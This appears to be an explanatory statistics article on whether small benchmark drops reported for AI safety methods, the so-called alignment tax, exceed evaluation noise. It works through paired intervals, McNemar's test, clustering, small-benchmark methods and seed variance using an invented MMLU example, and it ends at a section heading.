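# Do one- and two-point benchmark drops in AI safety papers exceed evaluation noise?

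## What a small reported drop can mean

A safety method is a change to a language model, or to the system around it, intended to make its output less harmful. The change can also reduce the model's general ability. Researchers estimate this loss by giving the model a standard test of knowledge or reasoning before and after the change. The drop is the earlier score minus the later one, and in papers that propose safety methods it is often one or two percentage points of accuracy.

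In an invented example, a model answers 70.0% of the 14,042 test questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, correctly before safety training and 68.8% after. It now misses 786 questions that it used to get right and correctly answers 618 that it used to miss, a net loss of 168 correct answers, or 1.2 points. A paper with these numbers would probably describe the method as "nearly free", or as having "negligible cost" to general capabilities.

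A reader could take that description in three ways:

- *This checkpoint lost little.* A checkpoint is one particular trained model, the product of a single training run. The claim concerns only the model that sat the exam.
- *This method costs little.* Anyone who adopts the method will run the training again, with a different random seed and probably on a different model. The claim concerns all those future runs, and the paper's checkpoint is a sample of one from them.
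- *We detected no loss.* This describes the evaluation more than the model. It is informative only if the evaluation would have caught a loss worth caring about.

It is easy to collect evidence about a checkpoint and then write a sentence about the method, because the words "negligible cost" fit both.

### Why the cost matters, and what people call it

Developers can try to make a model safer by training the finished model further, for instance on harmful requests paired with refusals. They can also filter the text that the model first learns from. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe earlier work in which removing some documents produced a model that wrote less harmful text but was slightly worse at modelling language. Developers can instead leave the model unchanged and add a classifier, a separate program that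 checks requests or answers and blocks the unsafe ones. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, object that such external guards add delay and complexity. A classifier doesn't remove any knowledge of virology from the model, but it can still lower a benchmark score if it blocks a harmless exam question about viruses.

A drop in performance matters mostly because it affects whether anyone uses the method. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates lost performance from development expense and from delay before release, and argues that in a competitive market, customers who care about a capability will move to a rival whose less aligned model is better at it. The essay also proposes measuring lost performance by the extra computing needed at answer time to win it back, which is a more commercial unit than benchmark points. If a developer must always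 generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. The essay suggests that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive for a product, while a tenfold or hundredfold tax could be tolerable for AI systems that do alignment research and have no customers to lose. Converting a 1.2-point drop on MMLU into this unit would require further experiments. Whether a drop is negligible therefore depends on who bears the loss, which is a reason to declare an acceptable limit before seeing the results.

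The word "tax" comes from this debate about adoption. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, measured it by testing models with and without a long prompt that demonstrated a polite, helpful assistant. They allowed for "bonuses" as well as taxes, and found both. With the prompt, their smaller models wrote worse code, while the two largest wrote better code. Ouyang and colleagues then used the term for GPT-3's losses on some public tests of reading comprehension, commonsense completion and translation when OpenAI fine-tuned it on human feedback.

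"Safety tax" is closely related to "alignment tax". In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave the name to the reasoning ability that large reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, lose in safety training. The *Alignment Tax* entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, treats the two terms as synonyms and includes developer time and computing in both.

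Formal definitions of the tax tend to blur the difference between a measured drop in score and a true loss of capability. Sun and colleagues define the tax as the evaluation score before alignment minus the score after. Under that definition, the 1.2 points in the invented example are the tax, which leaves no term for the loss that would remain if someone changed the questions or repeated the training. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a safety-training method for reasoning models, defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance if there is one and as zero otherwise. Applied to measured scores, this rule counts chance gains as zero but chance drops in full, so a batch of harmless methods would show a positive average tax. It is clearer to use two terms, "drop" for what researchers measured and "capability loss" for the true loss that the drop estimates.

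### How many questions make a point

A point means very different things on different utility benchmarks, the tests of general ability that researchers use to measure the capability cost.

| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Scoring | Questions in one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57 school, university and professional subjects | 14,042 | Choice among four options | About 140 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths word problems | 1,319 | Final number must match | About 13 |
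| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 198 | Choice among four options | About 2 |
| AIME | Competition mathematics | 30 a year | Final number must match | 0.3 (one problem is 3.3 points) |
| MT-Bench | Open-ended conversation | 80 | Another language model grades the replies from 1 to 10 | No direct equivalent |

The invented example has 168 missing answers, whereas a one-point drop on GPQA Diamond amounts to about two questions. Huang and colleagues report that one model fell from 55.56 to 54.55 on GPQA, which matches a change from 110 to 108 correct answers out of 198.

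One year's AIME has thirty problems, so if a model takes the exam once, its score can't drop by one point, because the smallest possible step is 3.3 points. Finer AIME figures come from averaging several attempts at the same problems. Averaging steadies the score, but thirty problems are still a small sample of mathematics. MT-Bench has no answer key, so its scores depend on a grader's judgment. A fall of 0.1 in its average grade could mean that eight of the 80 questions each came out one grade lower, and it could equally reflect a grader that gives lower grades to a new style of reply.

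At least one safety paper still uses most of these tests in 2026. Sun and colleagues use four of the five families (MMLU, GPQA, GSM8K and AIME), but not MT-Bench, along with newer tests of factual recall and instruction following. Although this is only one paper, it helps explain why old benchmarks remain in use in this literature after many of them have become too easy for frontier systems. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the top systems' scores bunch together. Sun and colleagues trained small open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, whose MMLU scores before safety training were 73.50 and 71.07, low enough to leave plenty of room for a loss to show.

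Papers may also use different numbers of questions from the same benchmark. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* doesn't mention using a subset of MMLU, but every MMLU score in its main results table is consistent with a test of exactly 1,400 questions, about a tenth of the full set. If the test did have 1,400 questions, one percentage point is 14 questions rather than about 140.

### What chance alone can do

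The statistics needed to read a drop are mostly the statistics of coin flips. Flip a fair coin 100 times and the share of heads will rarely be exactly 50%. It will typically miss by about 5 points, and this typical miss is the standard error. For a fair coin flipped $n$ times it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}},$$

so 10,000 flips bring it down to half a point. A hundred times the flips buys a tenth of the error, which is why precision gets expensive.

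The model answered all 14,042 questions, so its score on them is known exactly. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) treats those questions as a sample from a much larger "question universe", because the aim is to measure performance beyond the particular questions on the test. Another sample would have given a somewhat different score. This is an idealisation, since benchmark authors don't pick questions at random, but without something like it a score carries no information about questions outside the test.

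Suppose a coin of unknown fairness gives 45 heads in 100 flips. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, here from about 35% to 55%. Intervals built this way contain the true value 95% of the time. This one contains 50%, so the shortfall is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A fair coin would produce a result at least this lopsided more than 5% of the time. But the interval also contains 40%, so the result is consistent with both a fair coin and one badly biased toward tails.

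Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size. If a coin lands heads only 45% of the time, a test with 100 flips will detect the bias less than one time in five, while a test with 10,000 flips will almost certainly detect it. Anthropic makes the same point about evaluations with few questions, where small differences "will likely go undetected".

A drop that is "not statistically significant" does not by itself support any of the three readings of "negligible cost". Concluding that a checkpoint lost little requires the whole interval to lie below some tolerable loss, and the interval for a non-significant result can extend far above that. Concluding that a method causes little loss requires knowing how other training runs would turn out, which a significance test computed over questions does not measure. "We detected no loss" is literally true after any non-significant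 test, but a test with few enough questions will miss almost any loss.

A statistically significant drop can also be small. In the invented example, comparing the two models question by question puts the drop at roughly 0.7 to 1.7 points, which is clearly above zero. A developer who had decided beforehand to accept a two-point loss could still fairly say that this checkpoint lost little on MMLU.

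Many papers don't report a significance test at all. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The review covered benchmarks in general, so the share among safety papers could be higher or lower.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

All the error in the coin example is noise, which pushes the result sometimes up and sometimes down and shrinks with more flips. Bias pushes the result in the same direction every time, so more flips don't remove it. If the person counting misreads one tail in ten as a head, a million flips of a fair coin will give a result very close to 55% heads.

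Benchmark scores can also be biased. If a scoring program looks for the answer letter at the start of the reply, and safety training has taught the model to open with a cautious sentence, the program marks correct answers wrong and the drop overstates the loss of capability. Bias can also hide a loss, for example if the safety-training data includes some of the benchmark's questions. A larger test narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct either bias.

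Noise averages out only if researchers repeat the thing that varies. All 14,042 answers in the invented example come from the same training run, so averaging them reduces the noise from the choice of questions but not the noise from the random seed.

The errors that can affect a reported drop are easiest to take in order, starting with two fixed models and a single set of answers from each:

1. *The choice of questions.* Even with both models fixed, another set of questions would give another drop.
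2. *The training run and the answers.* Retraining with a new seed gives a different checkpoint, and one checkpoint can answer the same question differently on a second attempt.
3. *The prompt format and the scorer.* These can matter more than the intervention under study. Askell and colleagues found a small tax on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and also found that formatting choices moved Lambada scores by a much larger margin than their alignment prompt did.
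4. *Selection.* A team that tries six versions of a method on eight benchmarks has 48 drops to choose from, and some will look small by luck.

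## Putting an interval on the difference between two fixed models

If we hold fixed the two checkpoints, one from before safety training and one from after, and a single set of answers from each, only the choice of questions could have been different. The error from that choice is the easiest error in a reported drop to quantify, and anyone with the right counts can calculate it on a pocket calculator.

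### One score, then the gap between two

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas behind Anthropic's "question universe". If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is the coin-flip formula with $p$ in place of 0.5. In the invented example the original model scored 70.0% on 14,042 questions. Its standard error is 0.39 points, and 1.96 standard errors come to 0.76 points, so the 95% interval runs from 69.2% to 70.8%. For the safety-trained model, at 68.8%, it runs from 68.0% to 69.6%.

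The two intervals overlap, and it is tempting to conclude that the evaluation found no difference. But for the true difference to be zero, luck would have to have pushed the first score up and the second one down, both by a fair amount, and that is less likely than either piece of luck alone. For two independent scores, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2} = \sqrt{0.387^2 + 0.391^2} = 0.55 \text{ points}.$$

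The interval for the 1.2-point drop therefore runs from 0.12 to 2.27 points, which just excludes zero. This is an unpaired interval, which would be appropriate if the two models had been tested on different sets of questions.

### Comparing the models question by question

They sat the same exam. An unusually hard batch of questions would have lowered both scores and left the difference roughly where it was, so much of the luck in the two scores cancels. The unpaired formula ignores this. A paired comparison takes it into account by looking at what happened to each question, which in the invented example gives these counts:

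| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before training** | 9,043 | 786 |
| **Wrong before training** | 618 | 3,595 |

Each question has a value of +1 if the model lost it, −1 if the model gained it and 0 if nothing changed. The average of these values is the drop, (786 − 618) / 14,042, or 1.2 points. Squaring turns each −1 into 1, so the average of the squares is the share of questions that changed in either direction. This share, the churn, is 1,404 out of 14,042, or 10.0%.

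The variance of any set of numbers is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Dividing by $n$ and taking the root gives the standard error of the drop:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{churn} - \text{drop}^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1000 - 0.0120^2}{14{,}042}} = 0.0027.$$

That is 0.27 points, about half the unpaired figure, and the interval narrows to between 0.67 and 1.72 points. Because the squared drop is so small for drops of a point or two, precision depends almost entirely on the churn and the number of questions.

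The unpaired formula is a special case of the paired one, in which the two models' correct answers are independent. Models scoring 70.0% and 68.8% would then disagree on about 42% of questions, and using 42% as the churn in the paired formula gives the unpaired interval. A model and its safety-trained descendant will normally disagree on far fewer questions.

### Why two published accuracies are not enough

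A paper that reports only 70.0% and 68.8% gives the totals of the table above but not its four cells, and many different tables have the same totals. If the safety-trained model lost 168 questions and gained none, the churn would be 1.2% and the paired interval would run from 1.02 to 1.38 points. If instead the two models never missed the same question, the safety-trained model would have lost 4,381 and gained 4,213. The churn would then be 61%, and the interval would run from −0.10 to 2.49 points, which includes zero. Neither table is believable, but the accuracies alone can't rule out either one.

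One more number would settle it. A paper could print the churn, the counts of losses and gains, or the paired standard error itself. Miller suggests printing the correlation between the two models' scores across questions, from which a reader can compute

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2 - 2\,SE_1\,SE_2 \times \text{correlation}}.$$

In the invented example, the correlation is 0.76. The best option would be a file of per-item results, with one line per question recording whether each model got it right. Anyone could use that file to rebuild the whole table and check for the complications discussed later.

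Without any of this, a reader has to use the unpaired interval. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, tested the gaps between nine well-known models on MMLU, but only total accuracies were public, so the analysis had to treat the models as independent. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after a correction for the 36 possible pairings, including one of 1.3 points. Chandrahas argues that a paired test could only have reduced the number of unresolved gaps, since hard questions tend to be hard for every model.

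An interval that is too wide favors an author who claims that a safety method did not lower benchmark scores because the drop was not significant. Such an interval is usually called "conservative", which is correct when the claim is that a new model is better.

### The same drop on fewer questions

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes volunteers who check new implementations of benchmarks and often run only 10–20% of the questions to save money. If the invented evaluation had used 1,000 MMLU questions, with the same percentage drop and churn, it would have found 56 losses and 44 gains.

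| Calculation | Questions | Drop (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 14,042 | 1.2 | 0.12 to 2.27 |
| Paired | 14,042 | 1.2 | 0.67 to 1.72 |
| Unpaired | 1,000 | 1.2 | −2.84 to 5.24 |
| Paired | 1,000 | 1.2 | −0.76 to 3.16 |

With 1,000 questions, even the paired interval includes both a small improvement and a three-point loss. Someone who ran only this shorter version could report "no significant drop", although the same two models show a clear drop on the full test.

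Sun and colleagues seem to have used 1,400 questions, which is not much better. With 10% churn, the margin of error is about 1.7 points either way.

### McNemar's test

The table of losses and gains can also be used for a significance test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Suppose safety training made no difference to the model's true accuracy. Some answers would still change, but each change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The 9,043 questions that both models got right and the 3,595 that both got wrong have no bearing on which model is better. Under this assumption, the number of losses among the remaining 1,404 questions would behave like the number of heads in 1,404 flips of a fair coin.

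A fair coin would give 702 heads on average, with a standard deviation of $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{1{,}404}$, or 18.7. The model lost 786 questions, which is 84 too many, or about 4.5 standard deviations. Writing $b$ for the losses and $c$ for the gains, the general formula is

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}} = \frac{786 - 618}{\sqrt{1{,}404}} = 4.5.$$

McNemar's original statistic is the square of this, $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$, which is 20.1 here. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

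A computer can calculate the coin-flip probability exactly, without the approximation. The chance of 786 or more losses is about four in a million. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no true difference. It is one-sided because it counts only results in which the model got worse. A two-sided p-value would be twice as large. With 56 losses and 44 gains, the one-sided p-value is 0.14.

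The significance test and the paired interval use the same information and nearly always agree on whether zero is a plausible value. The interval is more useful for judging a safety method because it also gives an upper limit on the plausible loss. Even a tiny loss can produce a tiny p-value if the benchmark has enough questions.

### What real models do when nothing should change

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study of ways to make models cheaper to run, measured how much churn is normal. Safety training poses the same problem of deciding whether an altered model got worse when its score falls slightly.

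They mainly studied Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They ran it on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions, ranging from MMLU-Pro (a harder relative of MMLU) to competition mathematics. They pooled the questions as if they came from a single benchmark, which is one of several ways to combine benchmarks, and applied a one-sided exact McNemar test.

They first tried four things that in theory should not alter any answer: repeating the identical run, switching to different serving software, using one graphics processor instead of eight, and moving to an older type of processor. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Computers round numbers as they go, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which is sometimes enough to change which word the model picks. In the repeated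 run, 328 of the 331 changes were on the mathematics test. Losses and gains nearly balanced in all four cases, the overall score moved by at most 0.14 points, and the statistical test flagged none of them.

They then tried changes that might actually degrade the model. One of them stored the model's working memory of the text so far, and did the related arithmetic, with 8 bits per number instead of 16. Accuracy fell from 42.43% to 41.65%, a drop of 0.79 points before rounding. The counts were 1,241 losses and 1,042 gains, and the pooled p-value was about 0.00002. Applying the formulas above to these counts gives a paired interval of 0.42 to 1.16 points. The unpaired interval would be −0.07 to 1.65 points, which includes zero, so a reader with only the two accuracies would have called the drop noise.

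A different 8-bit version of the same model had almost as much churn, 8.7% against 9.0%, but it had 1,095 losses and 1,106 gains. So high churn shows that a model changed but doesn't by itself show that it got worse. When churn is higher, it takes more questions to determine whether the model got worse.

Kübler and colleagues compared their test with a rule of thumb from earlier work that treats a drop of up to 2 points as negligible. Under that rule, the 0.79-point drop counted as negligible, and so did a 1.73-point drop in a version with 4-bit weights, even though the p-value for the larger drop was below 10⁻¹⁴.

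A statistically significant drop can still be tolerable, as with the 0.79-point drop, whose whole interval lies below 2 points. But the rule depends only on the size of the drop, not on how precisely the evaluation measured it. A 1.7-point drop gets the same result whether it was measured on 25,282 questions or on a few hundred, even though with a few hundred the true loss could easily be five points.

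The paper also claims to detect drops as small as 0.3 points. This claim rests on a 70-billion-parameter model whose answers changed from right to wrong on 453 of 20,282 questions and from wrong to right on 395, with a pooled p-value of 0.025. That is rather weak evidence because the paper makes 17 comparisons, but the 0.61- and 0.79-point results are strong enough that the weakness doesn't matter much.

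Safety training may not produce the same churn, because it sets out to change how a model responds, whereas quantisation (storing a model's numbers with fewer bits) tries to reproduce the original model as closely as possible. One model in the paper was altered more heavily, by removing half of its weights and then training it further, and its churn was 21%. With that much churn, the interval for the invented 1.2-point drop would widen to 0.44–1.95 points. Authors should therefore report the churn they observed, because a figure borrowed from compressed models may be too low.

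A one-point drop does not represent the same loss of ability on every benchmark. Questions that every version of a model gets right, or that every version gets wrong, add nothing to a test of whether the model got worse. Kübler and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter model ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness added, and discarded the questions whose results never varied. This removed almost half of the test but kept 89% of the changed answers in the 8-bit comparison. The same damage would show up as a much larger drop on the shortened test because the total number of questions is smaller.

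### When questions come in groups

The formulas so far assume that each question is drawn independently. Some benchmarks violate this assumption badly. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors in such cases. For a drop, the calculation goes as follows. Take each question's value (+1, −1 or 0) and subtract the average drop. Add up the results within each group of related questions, square each group's total, and add up the squares. The standard error is the root of that sum divided by the number of questions:

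$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{groups}} \Big(\sum_{\text{questions in group}} (d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

If every group contains one question, this is the ordinary paired formula. Grouping makes little difference when losses and gains within a group tend to cancel, but when they mostly go in the same direction, the group totals are large and the standard error increases. In the extreme case, where 1,000 questions fall into groups of ten whose scores always rise or fall together, the test is only as informative as 100 independent questions, and the standard error is about 3.2 times the ordinary one.

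For single scores of Anthropic's models, Miller found that clustering multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP and by 1.88 on MGSM, which consists of 250 maths problems in ten languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, the factor was only 1.10. These factors don't transfer directly to a drop, because passage difficulty that both models share cancels out of a paired comparison. But a safety-trained model that refuses questions about poisons will lose every question on a passage about poisons, and those losses don't cancel. On average, clustering probably matters less for drops than for scores, but it could matter a great deal for the kind of damage that safety training might cause.

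Clustered errors need a reasonable number of groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this with one small mathematical model's answers to GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that produces many variants of grade-school maths problems from templates. Scores on 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, compared with 9.2 points for 100 problems made up of ten variants from each of ten templates. For the ten-template tests, an ordinary "95%" interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, a method related to clustered errors, raised this to 85%, still well short of 95%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, the same approach failed every time when all 40 tasks came from one code repository, because a single group has no between-group variation to measure.

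Qiu uses other data to estimate the correlation between results on related questions, then widens the ordinary interval. For groups of $m$ questions whose results have a correlation $\rho$, the interval's width is multiplied by $\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$. For ten variants and the measured correlation of 0.74, this factor is about 2.8, and the widened intervals had coverage close to their stated 95%.

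A group of questions should count as a cluster if another edition of the test would replace it with a new one, as it would a passage or a template. Another edition of MMLU would presumably cover the same 57 subjects, so the subjects need not be treated as clusters, even though a model's accuracy varies a lot between them. Qiu's results on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, suggest the same. Clustering by combinations of topic and difficulty appeared to work well, because these explained a good deal of the variation, but when every simulated test had the same mix of topics and difficulties, the ordinary intervals were already wide enough. Clustering MMLU by subject would make sense for drawing conclusions about academic subjects it leaves out, and would give a wider interval.

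### Very small benchmarks

The figure of 1.96 standard errors comes from the bell curve, which approximates averages well only when they cover many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers shouldn't rely on this approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated 80,000 evaluations, each with 3 to 100 questions and a known true accuracy, and counted how often each kind of interval contained that accuracy. The ordinary 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often on shorter tests.

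The ordinary interval can go wrong on a year's AIME, which has 30 problems. If a model solves 29, the interval runs from 90% to 103%. If it solves all 30, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to exactly 100%, although 30 correct answers don't prove that the model can never fail. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single score, avoids both problems. It includes every true accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is computed from that true accuracy instead of the observed score. This gives 88.6% to 100% for 30 out of 30, and 83.3% to 99.4% for 29 out of 30.

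The paired formula can also give too narrow an interval for a drop when few answers change. If no answer changed on AIME, the interval would run from 0 to 0. If the model lost four problems and gained none, the formula would give a drop of 13.3 points with an interval from 1.2 to 25.5, which excludes zero. But if gains and losses were equally likely, four changes would all go the same way one time in eight, so the exact two-sided McNemar p-value is 0.125.

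In simulations of paired comparisons on small tests, Bowyer and colleagues found that only the Bayesian methods remained reliable. These methods start by treating all accuracies as equally plausible, then give more weight to the combinations that fit the observed answers, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the weight. The starting assumption is debatable, especially for two versions of one model, whose accuracies are likely to be related. But when Bowyer and colleagues kept the assumption and simulated models whose true accuracies were unevenly spread, for example mostly high or mostly low, the Bayesian intervals still generally contained the true value at least as often as the ordinary ones.

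Under the exact McNemar test, a one- or two-point drop on GPQA Diamond cannot be significant at the 5% level if the model takes the benchmark only once. A given drop is the strongest evidence of damage when every changed answer is a loss. Even then, four losses give a one-sided p-value of 1/16, or 0.0625, and five give 1/32, or 0.031, so a model must end up at least five questions worse to reach the 5% level. Five questions are 2.5 points on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, and 16.7 points on AIME.

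Huang and colleagues report a fall from 110 to 108 correct answers out of 198. Here the two published accuracies are enough to show that the one-sided p-value is at least 0.25. With 11 losses and 9 gains, for instance, the ordinary paired interval for the drop would run from about −3.4 to 5.4 points. The normal approximation is only slightly off at 198 questions, so a better formula would hardly change the interval. The test has too few questions to tell us much about a loss of this size.

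Many papers average several attempts at each AIME or GPQA question, so an item's score can be a fraction between 0 and 1 and McNemar's table no longer applies. Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test instead. They compute the difference for each question, flip the signs at random many thousands of times, and count how often the resulting average is at least as large as the observed one. The repeated attempts have to be averaged first, because counting them as separate questions would treat thirty problems as several hundred.

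### Does a fixed benchmark have sampling error at all?

An obvious objection to everything above is that the models answered every question on MMLU, so nobody drew a sample that could introduce sampling error.

The textbook theory of surveys seems to support the objection. When a survey covers $n$ members of a population of $N$, the variance of its result includes a factor of $1 - n/N$. *Finite Population Sampling as n to N* (2026), which starts from such a fixed population, describes how the variability shrinks as the sample approaches full enumeration, and so treats the shrinkage as a matter of accuracy and no longer of inference. When the theory is applied to MMLU, $n = N$ and the factor is zero.

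This is correct if the question is how many fewer of these 14,042 items the safety-trained checkpoint answered correctly. The answer is 168, and it needs no interval. For the 1,000-question subset, the correction has little effect. If the aim is only to predict the drop on the full MMLU, the interval of −0.76 to 3.16 points narrows to −0.69 to 3.09.

But hardly anyone cares about those 14,042 items for their own sake, so Miller treats them as a sample from a larger universe of questions. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), a paper on statistical sampling, splits the total error into the error from seeing only some of a finite population and the error from that population itself being a sample from something larger. Answering every question removes only the first error, so the interval of 0.67 to 1.72 points describes the second.

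The larger population is hypothetical, and we use it to ask how much the result would vary if someone wrote another test in the same way. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) traces the idea of a hypothetical population to the statistician William Gosset, who wrote in 1908, under the pseudonym Student, that the indefinitely large population behind a sample "need not actually exist".

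The objection is still partly right. MMLU's questions are not a random sample, so the interval doesn't apply to questions of a very different kind. It covers only the variation that would come from using a second test much like the first, and readers should expect at least that much.

### Software

Free programs can do all of this, and some work with the output that evaluation tools already save. The LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks, reports a standard error for each score separately, so combining two of these errors gives the unpaired interval. It can also save the result for every question. Kübler and colleagues provide a script that runs the exact McNemar test and the permutation test on the per-question results.

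Chandrahas's Python package evalci reads files from the harness and from HELM, a similar tool from Stanford. It computes Wilson intervals, McNemar and permutation tests, and intervals based on resampling whole groups of related questions. Bowyer and colleagues offer the bayes_evals library for small benchmarks. For evaluations in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, Abbas and colleagues describe both the unpaired and paired calculations and link to a worked notebook.

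The function `binomtest` in SciPy, a standard scientific library for Python, computes the exact p-value for McNemar's test from the number of losses and the total number of changed answers, here 786 and 1,404, so the test doesn't need a special package. A paper that reports those two numbers and the number of benchmark questions also lets readers compute the ordinary paired interval.

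## Repeating the training and the answers

The paired interval in the invented example, 0.67 to 1.72 points, applies only to the two checkpoints tested. A developer who adopts the safety method will usually train a new checkpoint with a different random seed. The seed determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the training examples and the starting values of any weights that the method adds. A different seed therefore produces a slightly different model, whose drop might be 0.3 points or 2.5.

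The 786 losses and 618 gains don't show how large this variation is. Suppose the method does not lower scores on average, but this particular seed produced a model that is 1.2 points worse. That model would also score lower on a second test much like MMLU, and a significant result from McNemar's test would be correct. It would still be a mistake to conclude that the method lowers scores by 1.2 points on average.

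Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, checked for this problem by comparing pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. If seeds had no effect on true accuracy, about 5% of the pairs should differ significantly at the 5% level. More than 5% did on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, and fewer than 5% did on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense completion. So a significant difference in a test over questions is sometimes due only to the training seed, and the p-value doesn't show when this is the case.

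### Which errors shrink with what

Three kinds of error affect an average drop. Item error comes from the choice of questions. Generation noise is the variation in one checkpoint's score when it answers the same questions again. Seed variance is the variation between training runs that differ only in their seed. If $R$ training runs each answer $n$ questions $k$ times, and the original model supplies as many answers for comparison, then roughly

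$$\text{variance of the average drop} = \frac{V_{\text{item}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{gen}}}{n\,k\,R} + \frac{V_{\text{seed}}}{R}.$$

| Error | More questions | More answers per question | More training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item error | Shrinks | Stays | Stays |
| Generation noise | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Seed variance | Stays | Stays | Shrinks |

More questions reduce generation noise because the random variation in a model's answers is independent from one question to the next, so it mostly cancels over thousands of questions. Wang points out that noise from training seeds doesn't cancel this way. A seed changes the weights used for every question, so the answers can get better or worse together. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, call the result a "seed-level floor". Once a test is large enough,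 only more training runs make the comparison more precise.

More training runs can't substitute for more questions either. All the runs are normally tested on the same benchmark, so if MMLU contains unusually many questions of the kind that the method damages, every run will show too large a drop. Knopov and Shvai note that the spread between runs doesn't reveal this error. A paper that reports only the mean and standard deviation of eight runs therefore leaves out the error from the choice of questions. McNemar's test accounts for that error but not for the variation between training seeds.

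### Asking the same checkpoint again

Wang calls item error "data noise" and generation noise "prediction noise", and measures both for paired comparisons. The two variances add up to the "total noise". With one answer per question, the ordinary paired formula already measures this total, so the standard error of 0.27 points in the invented example includes generation noise. Separating the two parts is still useful because extra answers per question reduce only the generation noise.

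The study draws on millions of answers and more than 100,000 pairs of models. It mainly found that when two models are compared on the same questions, prediction noise (the randomness in each model's answers) usually exceeds data noise (the variation between questions). Questions differ greatly in difficulty, but pairing cancels much of that difference and none of the randomness in the answers. On MATH-500, where Wang had about 1,000 answers per question from each model, the data component of the standard error was typically less than half the prediction component. In SWE-bench Verified training curves for two models that started from the same checkpoint, it was about a sixth. This second comparison is closer to comparing a model with its safety-trained version.

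Averaging over many answers per question can let a small benchmark detect much smaller differences. For HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that two models scoring about 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant under the unpaired formula, or by 8 points under the paired one. With pairing and enough answers per question, a difference of 2 to 4 points is sufficient.

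The finding has exceptions, including some safety evaluations. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting what programs do, prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2. (Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word.) Many MMLU evaluations have almost no prediction noise because the model doesn't write an answer; the scoring program checks which of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability. Extra answers are therefore most useful on tests such as GSM8K and AIME, where the model writes out a solution.

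A rule from the same study gives an idea of the size. For many benchmarks, the variance of the difference on one question is close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy. On GSM8K's 1,319 questions, with both models at 70%, the standard error of the drop is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1{,}319}} = 1.26 \text{ points},$$

and the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 points either way. In Wang's model of question difficulty, generation noise alone accounts for this much, so a drop of one or two points would be unremarkable even if training had changed nothing. With ten answers per question from each model, the generation part falls to a margin of about 0.8 points.

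Scores vary more on very small tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each on three mathematics tests and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The 15-point figure looks more like a range, since independent answers to AIME's 30 problems can't produce a true standard deviation above 9.1 points. Even 5 points is far too much variation for a single run to reveal a one-point drop.

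Wang recommends estimating generation noise by measuring how much the answers vary within each question and averaging that over the questions. Running the whole benchmark several times and taking the standard deviation of the scores is more obvious, but it wastes most of the information. In a simulation with 100 questions and five repeats, the estimate based on total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate based on questions. The question-level method doesn't work for training seeds, because a seed affects many questions together. Seed noise has to be estimated from the total score of each run, and each score requires another training run.

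### Temperature zero is not deterministic

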